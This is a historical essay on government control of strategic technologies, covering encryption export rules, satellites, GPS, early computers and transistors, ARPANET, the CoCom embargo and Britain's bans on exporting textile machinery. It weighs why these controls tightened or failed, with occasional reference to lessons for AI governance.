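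In July of the same year, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. Meyer warned that papers on encryption could break the export rules because foreigners would hear or read them. The NSA maintained that he had written as a private citizen. The organizers passed the warning on to the speakers, several universities backed their professors, and the conference went ahead. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing was probably unconstitutional.

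The NSA had stronger powers under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under this law, the Patent Office shows certain applications to defence agencies and, if one objects, can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. In 1978, George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, a freelance inventor, received such orders at the NSA's request, though neither had government ties. Davida went public, and his chancellor denounced the order as an attack on academic freedom. Nicolai's case also caused an outcry in the press. The NSA had both orders lifted within months.

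The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then warned publicly in a 1979 speech that "unrestrained public discussion of cryptographic matters" would seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence. Leung reads the speech as a call for encryption to be classified from the moment it is created, like atomic data, but Congress never passed such a law.

Inman got a voluntary scheme. At his request, the American Council on Education formed a study group, which rejected compulsory controls but in 1981 proposed that researchers could send their papers to the NSA before publication. Many did, and the agency reportedly suggested changes to fewer than one in ten. The physicists' committee of 1940 had worked in much the same way, but its members feared a German bomb and mostly wanted secrecy themselves, whereas few cryptographers wanted it for their own papers. When the NSA asked for the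 suppression of a paper by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, the company agreed, but the NSA withdrew its request after one of the paper's reviewers put a copy on the internet.

Even for cryptography, control did not weaken steadily. In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that made the NSA responsible for securing government computer systems, including those holding "sensitive but unclassified" data. Congress gave much of this role to a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, in 1987.

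### How weak was a 40-bit key?

Exports were easier to control, because the government could refuse a licence without taking anyone to court. Computerwoche reports that until 1996 the rules prohibited the export of encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, with some exceptions, notably for banks. Within the United States, people could use keys of any length.

An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, and an eavesdropper who knows nothing else about it can try every possible string. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. The table shows how long a computer that tests a billion keys per second would take to try them all. On average it would find the right one halfway through.

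| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, about 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

A 128-bit key is therefore 2⁸⁸ times as strong as a 40-bit key, or about 300 million billion billion times. A billion such computers would still need about 11 trillion years, hundreds of times the age of the universe. Real computers in the mid-1990s were slower than the one in the example, but an attacker could use many of them. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

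Fifty-six bits was the key length of the Data Encryption Standard, which the American government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data and for private business. IBM had designed the cipher with a key more than twice as long, but shortened it at the NSA's insistence. Many people suspected that the agency wanted a cipher it could break. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke the standard in under three days.

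The export limit weakened encryption at home too. Many companies did not want to pay to make two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one everywhere. Some export-grade code stayed in web software, and in 2015 researchers showed how attackers could still exploit it.

### PGP, the Clipper chip and *Bernstein*

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a freelance programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone with a personal computer use public-key encryption for email. He feared that the government was about to tighten its control, and he wanted people to have the program first. Copies soon spread abroad, and volunteers from Amsterdam to Auckland helped with the next version. In 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann for a possible breach of the export rules, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source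 code as a book, because the rules on software did not cover printed pages. People bought the book, took it overseas and scanned it.

The government's alternative was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. Manufacturers would put the chip in telephones, where it would scramble calls with a much stronger cipher than the Data Encryption Standard. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would hold a copy of each chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain it and listen in. Companies did not have to use the chip, so this was not tight governance, but those that did would find it easier to get export licences.

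The government received 320 public comments on the Clipper chip, and all but two were negative. Companies doubted that foreign customers would buy a telephone to which Washington held the key, and civil-liberties groups suspected that the voluntary scheme would later become compulsory. FBI files released in 1995 showed that the bureau did intend to move towards making it compulsory. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, which made the telephones, found that users could keep the strong cipher while bypassing the part that gave police access. The Justice Department bought 9,000 of the devices to start the market, but all other buyers together bought fewer than 8,000. A second scheme in 1996, in which private companies would hold the keys, did little better.

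As a student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it, but the government told him he needed a licence under the export rules. In 1995 he sued, arguing that the rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A district court agreed, and so did a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that controls on encryption might also affect the rights of ordinary people as "potential recipients of encryption's bounty".

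The victory was incomplete. The appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the ruling, and the government changed its rules before the judges could decide. The case never reached the Supreme Court. As with *The Progressive* and its hydrogen-bomb article, the government gave way before the courts finally decided whether it had the power it claimed.

### The relaxations of 1996 to 2000

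The retreat took four years. In November 1996 Clinton ordered the transfer of commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department, which handles dual-use goods. The Federal Register's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), which carried out the order, let firms export 56-bit products only if they promised to build or market products whose keys could be recovered. The government was still trying to get the Clipper idea adopted, now by offering export permission in return.

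In 1998 the US government dropped most of its conditions on exporting 56-bit encryption products and allowed stronger encryption for some buyers, such as insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms. In September 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it announced that firms could export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries that it accused of supporting terrorism. The rules took effect in January 2000. Exporters still had obligations to the government, but it no longer tried to keep strong encryption from most foreign buyers.

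US intelligence agencies kept looking for ways around encryption. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly been weakening commercial products and technical standards, which did not restrict anyone's right to develop or sell encryption. In 2016 the FBI tried to force Apple to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, then withdrew when it found another way to unlock it.

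### Why the controls failed

The government lost control of cryptography once people who had never worked for it could make the important discoveries. It could bind its own cryptographers with contracts and clearances, as the Manhattan Project had bound its physicists, but Diffie, Hellman and Davida had signed no such agreements. Software made control much harder, because a copy of PGP costs nothing to make and nobody can recall it, whereas centrifuges have to be shipped. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts this difference between physical and non-physical assets among the main lessons of nuclear technology, encryption, the internet and genetic engineering.

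Foreign suppliers removed much of the remaining reason for export controls. By the mid-1990s an industry association had counted 210 encryption products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it, so a foreign government or criminal who could not buy an American product could buy another. The association represented firms that wanted the rules relaxed, and a count of products is weak evidence of their quality, but the National Academies' committee, which had less at stake, also advised loosening the controls. By 2016 a worldwide survey had found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States.

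Commercial demand was probably the decisive reason the government relaxed its export rules on encryption. Researchers and civil-liberties groups had objected to the rules since the 1970s, but the government kept them until banks, software companies and online shops needed strong encryption to do business and members of Congress from both parties were sponsoring bills on their behalf. The courts added pressure, since *Bernstein* made it likely that the government would lose a major case if it waited. The two influences are hard to separate because the final relaxation came within months of both the appeals court's ruling and the strongest push in Congress.

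The claim that the controls failed also needs some qualification. They did not prevent the spread of strong encryption, but the FBI thought they had slowed it, and surveys in the 1990s found that surprisingly few people used encryption at all. An agency that intercepts messages may count a ten-year delay as a success.

### Satellites and their owners

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik 1, on 4 October 1957. Leung reports that the two superpowers launched 93 per cent of all satellites from then until 1990, and about 70 per cent of those launched during the space race were military. In August 1960 an American satellite returned film of the Soviet Union for the first time, on a supposedly civilian mission called Discoverer 14. The American government did not admit the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran such satellites, until 1992.

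Communications satellites had a more commercial start. In 1959 the large telecommunications companies spent more on space research than the new civilian space agency, NASA. Hughes Aircraft developed its first satellite design with its own money. In December 1960 President Eisenhower endorsed "aggressively encouraging private enterprises" to run satellite links for profit. But the companies still needed government rockets, and the government did not want the telephone company AT&T to dominate the business.

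Congress considered three bills on satellite communications. One would have given the system to the existing telecommunications companies and another to the state. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 took a middle course and created Comsat, a for-profit company owned by telecommunications firms and members of the public. The president supervised Comsat, the State Department guided its dealings with foreign countries, and it had an effective monopoly on America's international satellite links. The act put a binding limit on ownership only five years after Sputnik, so satellites fit well with the claim that strategic technologies are tightly governed at first. But its purpose was to get a worldwide commercial service running quickly under American leadership, not to keep the technology secret.

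Comsat lost its monopoly gradually. In 1972 regulators let other companies run satellites for traffic within the United States. By the 1990s private operators were competing with Intelsat, the international consortium in which Comsat represented the United States, and Intelsat itself became a private company in 2001.

Government control of launches tightened and then loosened. For a time the law made NASA's Space Shuttle the sole provider of civilian launches, and companies that built other rockets began to shut down production. After the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, the fleet stopped flying, and in December President Reagan ended the monopoly and invited private firms back. The government had pushed them out because it wanted customers for the shuttle, and national security had little to do with the decision.

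Commercial imaging opened more slowly, because good photographs from orbit were what spy satellites were built to provide. A 1984 law encouraged companies to sell pictures from the government's Landsat satellites, which showed farmland well but could not show vehicles. In 1994 the Clinton administration agreed to license private satellites with much sharper cameras, and in 1999 an American company launched Ikonos, which could show objects about one metre across. The licence let the government order the company to stop taking or selling pictures in a crisis. When the United States attacked Afghanistan in 2001, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to Ikonos's pictures of the country instead of using this power.

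Governments have kept one kind of control over private space activity throughout. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorize and supervise them. Private firms can now own satellites and rockets, but they still need government permission to launch them.

### GPS and the decision to build Galileo

Control of the Global Positioning System (GPS) has been subtler. The American armed forces built it, launched the first satellite in 1978 and still run it. Anyone may make or own a receiver, and the signal is free. But the military deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability, which could make civilian position readings wrong by up to 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the errors.

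The policy backfired at least once. In the Gulf War of 1991 the army ran short of military receivers and gave soldiers civilian ones, so it had to switch the errors off. Clinton ended the practice permanently in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight. By then engineers had found ways to correct the errors by comparing the signal with that of a ground station at a known position.

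The United States kept the ability to deny others the GPS signal in a crisis, and *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that this possibility was enough to make other countries build their own systems. Between them, Europe, China and Russia have spent tens of billions of dollars on Galileo, BeiDou and GLONASS, a Soviet system that Russia revived. Europe is the most telling case because its governments were American allies. They had little reason to expect Washington to cut them off, but no assurance could remove the risk, and their aircraft, ships and telephone networks were coming to depend on a service run by a foreign military.

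European governments feared losing access to GPS, but they also wanted work for their own space industries and a share of the market for receivers. Still, ministers approved the money for Galileo in 2002, two years after the United States stopped adding errors to civilian GPS signals, because they wanted a system that nobody else could switch off, not only better accuracy. GLONASS is weaker evidence that governments built their own systems for fear of losing access, since the Soviet Union began it during the Cold War and would have wanted its own system whatever the Americans did with GPS.

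### Export rules that changed direction

The United States has moved commercial satellites back and forth between two sets of export rules. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) treat an item on the Munitions List as a weapon, even if the buyer is a television company in Canada. The Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods are usually easier to satisfy. Before 1992, according to The Space Review, the State Department's rules covered everything related to making satellites.

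| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1990 | After the killings around Tiananmen Square, Congress blocks launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets, unless the president grants a waiver | Tighter |
| 1992 | Some communications satellites move to the Commerce Department | Looser |
| 1993 | New sanctions on China, over missile technology sent to Pakistan, halt several launch contracts | Tighter |
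| 1994 | After lobbying by the industry, the sanctions end | Looser |
| 1996 | The remaining commercial communications satellites move to the Commerce Department | Looser |
| March 1999 | Congress sends all of them back to the State Department | Tighter |
| 2014 | Most commercial satellites return to the Commerce Department | Looser |

The reversal of 1999 began on 15 February 1996, when, according to Milbank's *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress*, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-made satellite failed. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, gave the Chinese findings from an inquiry into the crash. Rockets that launch satellites have much in common with those that deliver warheads, and critics said the findings would make China's missiles more reliable. At least three classified studies reportedly found that sharing them had harmed national security. According to Leung, the investigations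 never produced conclusive proof against the companies, but both paid large settlements to protect their chances of getting future licences.

Besides launches in China, the new rules covered sales to allies, university research on satellites and even the smallest components. Intelsat complained of delays to shipments of screws and threatened to move its headquarters abroad. Because a single American part could bring a foreign satellite under the rules, European manufacturers had good reason to stop buying American parts. The French company Alcatel advertised an "ITAR-free" spacecraft.

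In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2013, Congress allowed the president to relax export controls on satellites. According to the Office of Space Commerce, the State and Commerce departments published proposed rules in May 2013 and final rules a year later.

### Did the rules cost American firms their market?

American manufacturers certainly lost ground, but the sources disagree about how much, partly because they measure different things.

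- Leung gives a fall in the American share of the world satellite market from 65 per cent in 1997–1999 to 40 per cent in 2001 and 2002.
- Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* counts orders for commercial communications satellites, and puts the share at about 80 per cent in the late 1990s and about 50 per cent in 2000.
- Via Satellite (2000) found that American firms won only 38 per cent of satellite contracts in the first seven months of that year.
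- Breaking Defense cites a drop in the American share of all space commerce from about 70 per cent to under 30 per cent by 2008.

Estimates of the money lost vary even more widely. The Space Review estimated from interviews with executives that satellite makers lost between $2.5 billion and $6 billion from 1999, while the industry's trade association claimed losses of $21 billion and about 9,000 jobs a year for 1999 to 2009. Both estimates come largely from people who wanted the rules changed.

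The size of the decline is more certain than how much of it the rules caused. Via Satellite noted that worldwide revenue from satellite manufacturing had fallen from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, so American firms were losing share in a shrinking market. The late 1990s were also an unusually high baseline, because American companies were then building two huge constellations, Iridium and Globalstar, mostly for American customers. Leung also cites a fall in the American share of satellite components from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999, but most of that period came before the new rules took effect, and during part of it the government was making exports easier.

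The best evidence that the rules did harm comes from the actions of particular customers and competitors. Telesat Canada chose a French satellite in 2003 rather than risk licensing trouble with its longstanding American suppliers. The German firm DaimlerChrysler Aerospace decided to drop its American subcontractors. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004. These cases show that allies made an effort to avoid American parts, but they don't give a precise figure for the damage.

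Foreign competition therefore weakened the case for both sets of controls, yet Congress could still tighten those on satellite exports in 1999, just as the government was giving up on controlling encryption. A communications satellite weighs tons, only a handful of companies can build one, and it has to pass through a port or an airport and then wait for a rocket. Officials who had relaxed satellite controls in 1996 could still locate every satellite three years later, which they could not have done with copies of PGP.

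## Why were computers, transistors and the internet left comparatively open?

The US military paid for ENIAC, the first large electronic computer in the United States, and for the network that grew into the internet. It also bought most of the early transistors. Yet Americans could build, own and write about all three technologies within a few years of their invention, and in most cases from the start. Later controls applied mainly to exports.

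### Colossus and ENIAC

In 1943 Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, and about fifty colleagues built Colossus, an electronic machine for breaking Lorenz, a German teleprinter cipher. It first worked on 8 December and was first used on a real message the following February. By the time Germany surrendered, ten were running at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. The authorities then broke all but two into pieces too small to show what the machines had done, and kept their existence secret until the mid-1970s.

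The US Army kept ENIAC secret during the war but made it public soon afterward. The Army had hired the Moore School of Electrical Engineering at the University of Pennsylvania to build the machine for calculating artillery tables. ENIAC's first large job, in late 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. In February 1946 the Army showed the machine to reporters, and it made the front page of the *New York Times*.

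The design of ENIAC's successor, EDVAC, had already begun to circulate. In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann drafted a report on a computer that would keep its program in the same memory as its data, as nearly all computers have done since. Herman Goldstine, the Army's officer on the project, sent the draft to 24 people involved, and copies soon spread through America and Britain. Goldstine's decision to share it reflected his own enthusiasm more than Army policy. In 1947 Army lawyers decided that the report counted as a publication, so ENIAC's designers could no longer patent what it described.

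The sharing of computer designs was more deliberate in 1946, when the Army and Navy paid for an eight-week summer lecture course at the Moore School. The people who had built ENIAC taught 28 invited students how to design computers. Maurice Wilkes came from Cambridge for the last part of the course, and by May 1949 his computer, EDSAC, was running.

The tight secrecy around Colossus was about codebreaking, and only incidentally about computers. Colossus had only one purpose, so anyone who learned about it would have learned that Britain could break the kind of cipher it was built to attack, which other countries might still be using. ENIAC revealed only that the US Army could calculate quickly. Britain did not stop anyone from building computers. Max Newman, who had run the section that used Colossus, set up a laboratory at Manchester University, where a computer ran a stored program in June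 1948. Harry Fensom, another Colossus veteran, used its engineering in ERNIE, the machine that picked the winning numbers for a government savings lottery.

### How Bell Labs avoided a secrecy order

A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current, as the valves in ENIAC and Colossus did, but is far smaller and more reliable. The telephone company AT&T paid for the invention itself, at its research arm, Bell Labs. *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) dates the first success to 16 December 1947. A week later, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain used the device to amplify speech for the laboratory's executives.

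The company, not the government, then kept the transistor secret for six months. According to *The Break from Bell* (Hoddeson, 2002), Bell executive Mervin Kelly copied the Manhattan Project's procedures and gave the work a code name while lawyers prepared the patents. Bardeen and Brattain could not publish, and they worried that physicists at Purdue University would do so first.

Bell Labs showed the transistor to military officers on 23 June 1948, a week before announcing it at a press conference. PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999), which misdates the meeting to 1949, reports that some officers wanted to keep the device secret at least until people understood it better, but none raised an objection with Bell. In a 1974 interview, the American Institute of Physics' *Walter Brattain*, Brattain said Bell chose not to ask whether the transistor should be classified, because an officer who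 was asked would find it safer to say yes. Bell instead told the officers when it would announce the device, so that anyone who wanted to stop the announcement would have to take responsibility for doing so.

In Hoddeson's slightly different account, Bell felt obliged to obtain a military release, and Bardeen and Brattain asked the *Physical Review* to hold their paper until they heard, in June, that the device would not be classified. The two accounts are consistent if Bell treated the officers' silence as the release. In both, the military had a real opportunity to object and did not.

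The officers also had less power over Bell than the Army had over the Manhattan Project's physicists, because no military contract covered the transistor's invention and Congress did not pass the Invention Secrecy Act until 1951. Still, Bell did a great deal of defence work and would have found it hard to refuse an explicit request.

Keeping the transistor secret might not have delayed others for long. In Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker were working on a similar device and filed for a patent on 13 August 1948, though they did not fully understand how it worked.

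### Selling the recipe for $25,000

The published discovery did not explain how to manufacture transistors, so Bell taught other companies in two stages. The first was a five-day symposium at Bell Labs in September 1951, where nearly 300 guests learned what transistors could do. Bell Telephone Record's *1951 Transistor Symposium* (1951), a report in the company's own magazine, says the armed services nominated their own people and contractors. The material was "restricted", then the lowest grade of military secrecy, and everyone attending was an American citizen or had military clearance. The military had added some secrecy three years after passing up the chance to classify the invention.

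Foreign companies soon gained access to the technology despite the restriction. In April 1952 Bell held a second symposium, lasting eight or nine days, which covered manufacturing and included a visit to its transistor factory. Counts of the companies present range from 20 to 40, but EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75* uses the figures in Bell's own history, 26 American licensees and 14 foreign ones. The foreign licensees included Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands.

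Bell charged $25,000 in advance for a transistor licence and credited the fee against later royalties, according to Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger's *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (2021). The paper compares Bell's transistor patents with other firms' patents from the same year and technical field that had been cited as often before 1952. Once the licensing began, new patents cited Bell's much more often than the others, and small, young companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase. Later royalty cuts had no further effect, so access and instruction seem to have mattered more than the price.

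In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to break up AT&T's telephone business. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues report in *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* (2017) that the decree opened 7,820 patents to everyone free of charge and barred AT&T from industries other than telecommunications. Over the next five years, other companies' patents cited the newly free ones 17 per cent more than they otherwise would have. Transistor patents did not account for this increase, probably because any firm with $25,000 had been able to use them since 1952. The decree constrained AT&T by forcing it to share the technology, whereas tight governance would have restricted who could have it.

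### Who could use ARPANET?

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) started ARPANET in October 1969 so that researchers in different places could share computers. Only approved sites could connect. Most belonged to universities and companies working for ARPA or other government agencies, and their staff were supposed to use the network only for official business. Many computer science departments could not connect because they had no defence contract, so in 1981 the National Science Foundation began paying for a separate network, CSNET, to serve them. The Pentagon moved its military sites to a network of their own in 1983 and closed ARPANET in 1990.

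These rules covered a government-owned network and did not stop anyone from building another. Telenet, a commercial network that also sent data in small packets, opened in 1975. The protocols, the conventions that let different computers communicate, were public. From April 1969 ARPANET's engineers discussed them in openly circulated memos called Requests for Comments. In May 1974 an engineering journal published Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn's method for joining separate networks, and ARPANET adopted TCP/IP, the protocols that grew out of it, on 1 January 1983. Nobody needed a clearance or a licence to write software that used them.

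From 1986 the National Science Foundation ran a larger successor, NSFNET. It allowed traffic for research and education but barred most commercial use, mainly because taxpayers were paying for the network. Private operators got round the ban in 1991 by linking their own networks directly. In 1992 Congress let the foundation carry other traffic if this would also benefit researchers. The restriction ended on 30 April 1995, when the foundation shut down its main network and left the traffic to commercial operators.

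### The embargo on the communist countries

Computers and transistors did face one binding limit early on, which was export controls. The American government had controlled exports in some form since July 1940, according to the National Academies, and in 1949 Congress extended the controls because of the Cold War. That November the United States and its allies agreed to form the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept common lists of goods that members would not sell to communist countries without the others' consent.

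*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as a body that was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish members that broke its rules. Its decisions had to be unanimous. It kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and fell to 118 by July 1958.

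The CoCom embargo almost certainly covered computers and transistors before either was ten years old, so both literally fit the claim that strategic technologies are controlled early. But Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* notes that CoCom also banned exports of typewriters in its early years. An embargo that wide is better evidence about relations with the Soviet Union than about how governments treat strategic technologies. American firms could still develop computers, publish their designs, sell them at home and make most sales to allies. The rules on encryption were much stricter, because exporters needed a licence even to sell to friendly customers.

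Controls aimed specifically at powerful computers came later. In the mid-1960s the United States refused to let American companies sell large computers to France's nuclear weapons programme, and in 1966 the French government began subsidizing a domestic computer industry. Cain's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how CoCom's embargo narrowed over the decades from a vast range of goods to high technology. By the 1970s Britain could sell its slower computers to the East, while the United States strictly controlled sales of faster ones.

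Companies constantly pressed for exceptions to the embargo. The value of the exceptions CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Computers were among the items companies most often asked to sell, and about half of all requests came from the United States, the member reputed to want the strictest embargo.

Smugglers supplied some of the goods that export rules blocked. Lotysz's *Circumventing restrictions* describes a company that illegally exported more than $800,000 worth of data-processing equipment to Poland and other communist countries in 1974. Its president was fined $10,000 and lost his export rights for five years. Galeev and Sastry, who compare CoCom with the American controls on AI chips since 2022, found that Soviet agencies also wasted much of their opportunity by bidding against one another. A truck factory, a tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic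 Committee might all try to buy the same IBM computer.

CoCom dissolved in 1994, but the United States kept its own export limits on supercomputers. Rules based on speed quickly went out of date. Under the system that President Clinton introduced in 1996, a civilian buyer in a country such as China, Russia or India could have a computer capable of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without an individual licence, while the limit for military buyers there was 2,000 million. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer by surrounding it with tanks, because the export rules treated it as a supercomputer. By January 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 million, because ordinary processors kept exceeding the old limits.

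### Which explanation fits?

The antitrust suit, a popular explanation for the transistor's openness, helps to explain the licences but not Bell's announcement of the invention, which came about six months before the suit. Nagler and colleagues report that AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to the company's market power by charging high prices. Bell's engineers had another motive. In PBS's *Sharing the Technology* (1999), Jack Morton, who led transistor development, compares sharing the invention to casting bread on the water and says that "sometimes it comes back angel food cake". He thought Bell could not make every improvement itself and would gain from other companies' work.

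Transistor technology probably stayed open after 1951 mainly because the armed services wanted many suppliers. *Crystal Fire #7* (2019), a blogger's notes on a history of the transistor, describes the conflict between this aim and the military's wish for secrecy. Every additional manufacturer had to learn how to make transistors, and many of the best candidates also sold to civilians. Morgan McMahon, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft who attended the first symposium, recalled in *The Great Transistor Symposium of 1951* (McMahon, 1990) that a national transistor industry served both Bell and the military. The same reasoning applies to the Moore School lectures, since the Army and Navy needed suppliers who knew how to build computers.

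Civilian demand better explains why the technologies stayed open than why they started that way. Nobody had bought a transistor when the officers met in June 1948. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*, only seven companies sold computers in the United States between 1950 and 1959, and nobody yet knew how large the market would be. But by 1955 the federal government was buying only 38 per cent of American semiconductors by value, and the civilian market soon became very large. Transistor sales rose from 1.3 million in 1954 to about 850 million in 1966, according to Invention & Technology. By then, tight control would have hurt a large industry and its customers.

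Officials may also have failed to see how important these technologies would become. This is plausible for the transistor, which the *New York Times* reported in a few words on page 46, and more so for the internet, which was mostly a convenience for researchers in its first ten years. If few people in government before 1979 expected the internet to affect national power, it was not yet a strategic technology and is a weaker counterexample to the early-control claim than its later importance suggests. Computers are a stronger counterexample because the Army knew how useful they were, having paid for ENIAC and seen it work on the hydrogen bomb before showing it to the press.

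The best explanation for the openness of computers is that the US government could protect its most valuable secrets without restricting the machine. The Army could publicize ENIAC while keeping secret the bomb calculation run on it, and it could buy later computers from companies that also sold them to banks. Britain hid Colossus because revealing the machine would have revealed most of the secret. Nuclear technology posed a similar difficulty on a much larger scale, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

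## What happened to strategic technologies that began in civilian hands?

The American government paid for ENIAC and ARPANET, so it could decide from the start what outsiders would learn about them. It could not do this with civilian-first technologies, which inventors, firms or university researchers begin for civilian ends. Officials have to notice such a technology before they can control it, and by then other people already own it. This is a reason to expect late control, and control did come late for aircraft and genetic engineering. Britain acted sooner on cotton machinery and radio. It banned exports of cotton machinery five years after Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine, and it made radio users apply for licences eight years after the first radio patent.

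### Britain's bans on exporting machines and skilled workers

Arkwright, a Lancashire wigmaker, patented the water frame in 1769, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Textile Industry in the British Industrial Revolution*. The water-powered machine spun cotton on many spindles at once. The British and French governments both knew such machines were valuable. From the 1750s France employed John Holker, an exile from Lancashire, to bring its cotton industry up to English standards, and he smuggled in English workers and machines. In 1799, at the trial of a French businessman's associates for industrial espionage, an English judge said that "the great resources of the country are our manufactures".

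Parliament was trying to keep industrial skill in Britain long before Arkwright. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major acts between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. After the financier John Law recruited 200 to 300 people for France, Parliament passed the act of 1719, which punished anyone who enticed skilled workers abroad. In 1750 it banned exports of tools for making woollen and silk cloth, and in 1774 it extended the ban to cotton and linen. Recruiters risked a £500 fine and a year in prison, while exporters risked a £200 fine, a year in prison and the loss of their machines.

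Cotton machinery therefore fits the early-control claim, even if "early" means within five years. But the policy predated the invention, as it did with encryption, and applied only at the border. Inside Britain, anyone could build and run a spinning machine, subject to Arkwright's patent.

The most famous breach came in 1789. Samuel Slater had learned to run Arkwright's machines at a Derbyshire mill, where he rose from apprentice to overseer. He decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a machine-builder a reward. The National Park Service's *Early American Manufacturing* recounts that he passed as a farmer and sailed, having memorized the details of the water frame. According to Housman's *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*, on 2 December he offered his services to Moses Brown of Rhode Island, whose family firm had tried and failed to start a spinning mill.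 A year later the mill at Pawtucket was running with a workforce of nine children.

Slater's mill opened 21 years after Arkwright's patent, and the bans may explain part of the delay. In 1783 someone smuggled a spinning mule, a later and more complicated machine, from England to Philadelphia, but nobody there managed to assemble it. Jeremy concludes that at first a new machine was of little use without a mechanic who knew it. By the 1820s, London toolmakers were telling Parliament that the French could copy a textile machine from the drawings in an encyclopaedia, but Manchester manufacturers thought the French would need a full-sized example. Jeremy suspects that the Londoners, who had built few textile machines, overestimated their foreign rivals.

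Americans did not object to such bans in principle. In 1788 Pennsylvania imposed its own two-year ban on exporting textile machines. It exempted the wire brushes that workers used to straighten cotton and wool, because Philadelphia made enough of them to supply the whole continent.

### How well did the bans work?

Workers could leave Britain fairly easily because port officials couldn't reliably tell a spinner from a farm labourer. Historians have traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who settled in France between 1710 and 1800. The law frightened recruiters, and the authorities arrested some of them, but it also discouraged emigrants from coming home, since they faced prosecution if they did.

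Machines were harder to hide, but smugglers moved them at regular prices. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, the record of an 1841 parliamentary debate, quotes machine-makers who put the premium at 40 to 50 per cent of the value for bulky machines and about 25 per cent for everything a cotton mill needed. One exporter sent out 500 "spiral cutters", which trimmed woollen cloth, under the name of chaff cutters, and boasted about it. When the Board of Trade, which administered the ban, refused another man a licence, he replied that his machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway. Customs officers admitted that they could hardly tell a banned machine from a permitted one. According to Hansard, an MP reported in 1825 that France charged a 35 per cent duty on machines that had left Britain legally, but readily admitted any that the importer swore were contraband.

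Much of this evidence comes from machine-makers and their allies in Parliament, who wanted the ban lifted and had good reason to make it look futile. But the government's own papers support the same conclusion. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) examined the Board of Trade's records and found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and harder to enforce. From about 1807, the Board largely stopped trying to enforce it.

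The worst contradiction came in 1824, when Parliament let skilled workers emigrate but kept the ban on exporting machines because textile manufacturers feared foreign competition. A French mill-owner could now legally hire a British loom-builder but not buy the looms he built. Hansard's report of an 1826 debate includes a complaint from Manchester machine-makers that they could not fill £20,000 of foreign orders, while foreigners in the town were hiring their unemployed workmen. The MP Joseph Hume thought it would be wiser "to send the machines abroad, and to keep the workmen at home".

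From 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports of some machines that were otherwise banned. By 1843 it had received 2,098 applications and refused about one in ten. The official value of legal machinery exports rose from £60,028 in 1831 to £387,096 in 1840. Parliament ended the ban in 1843.

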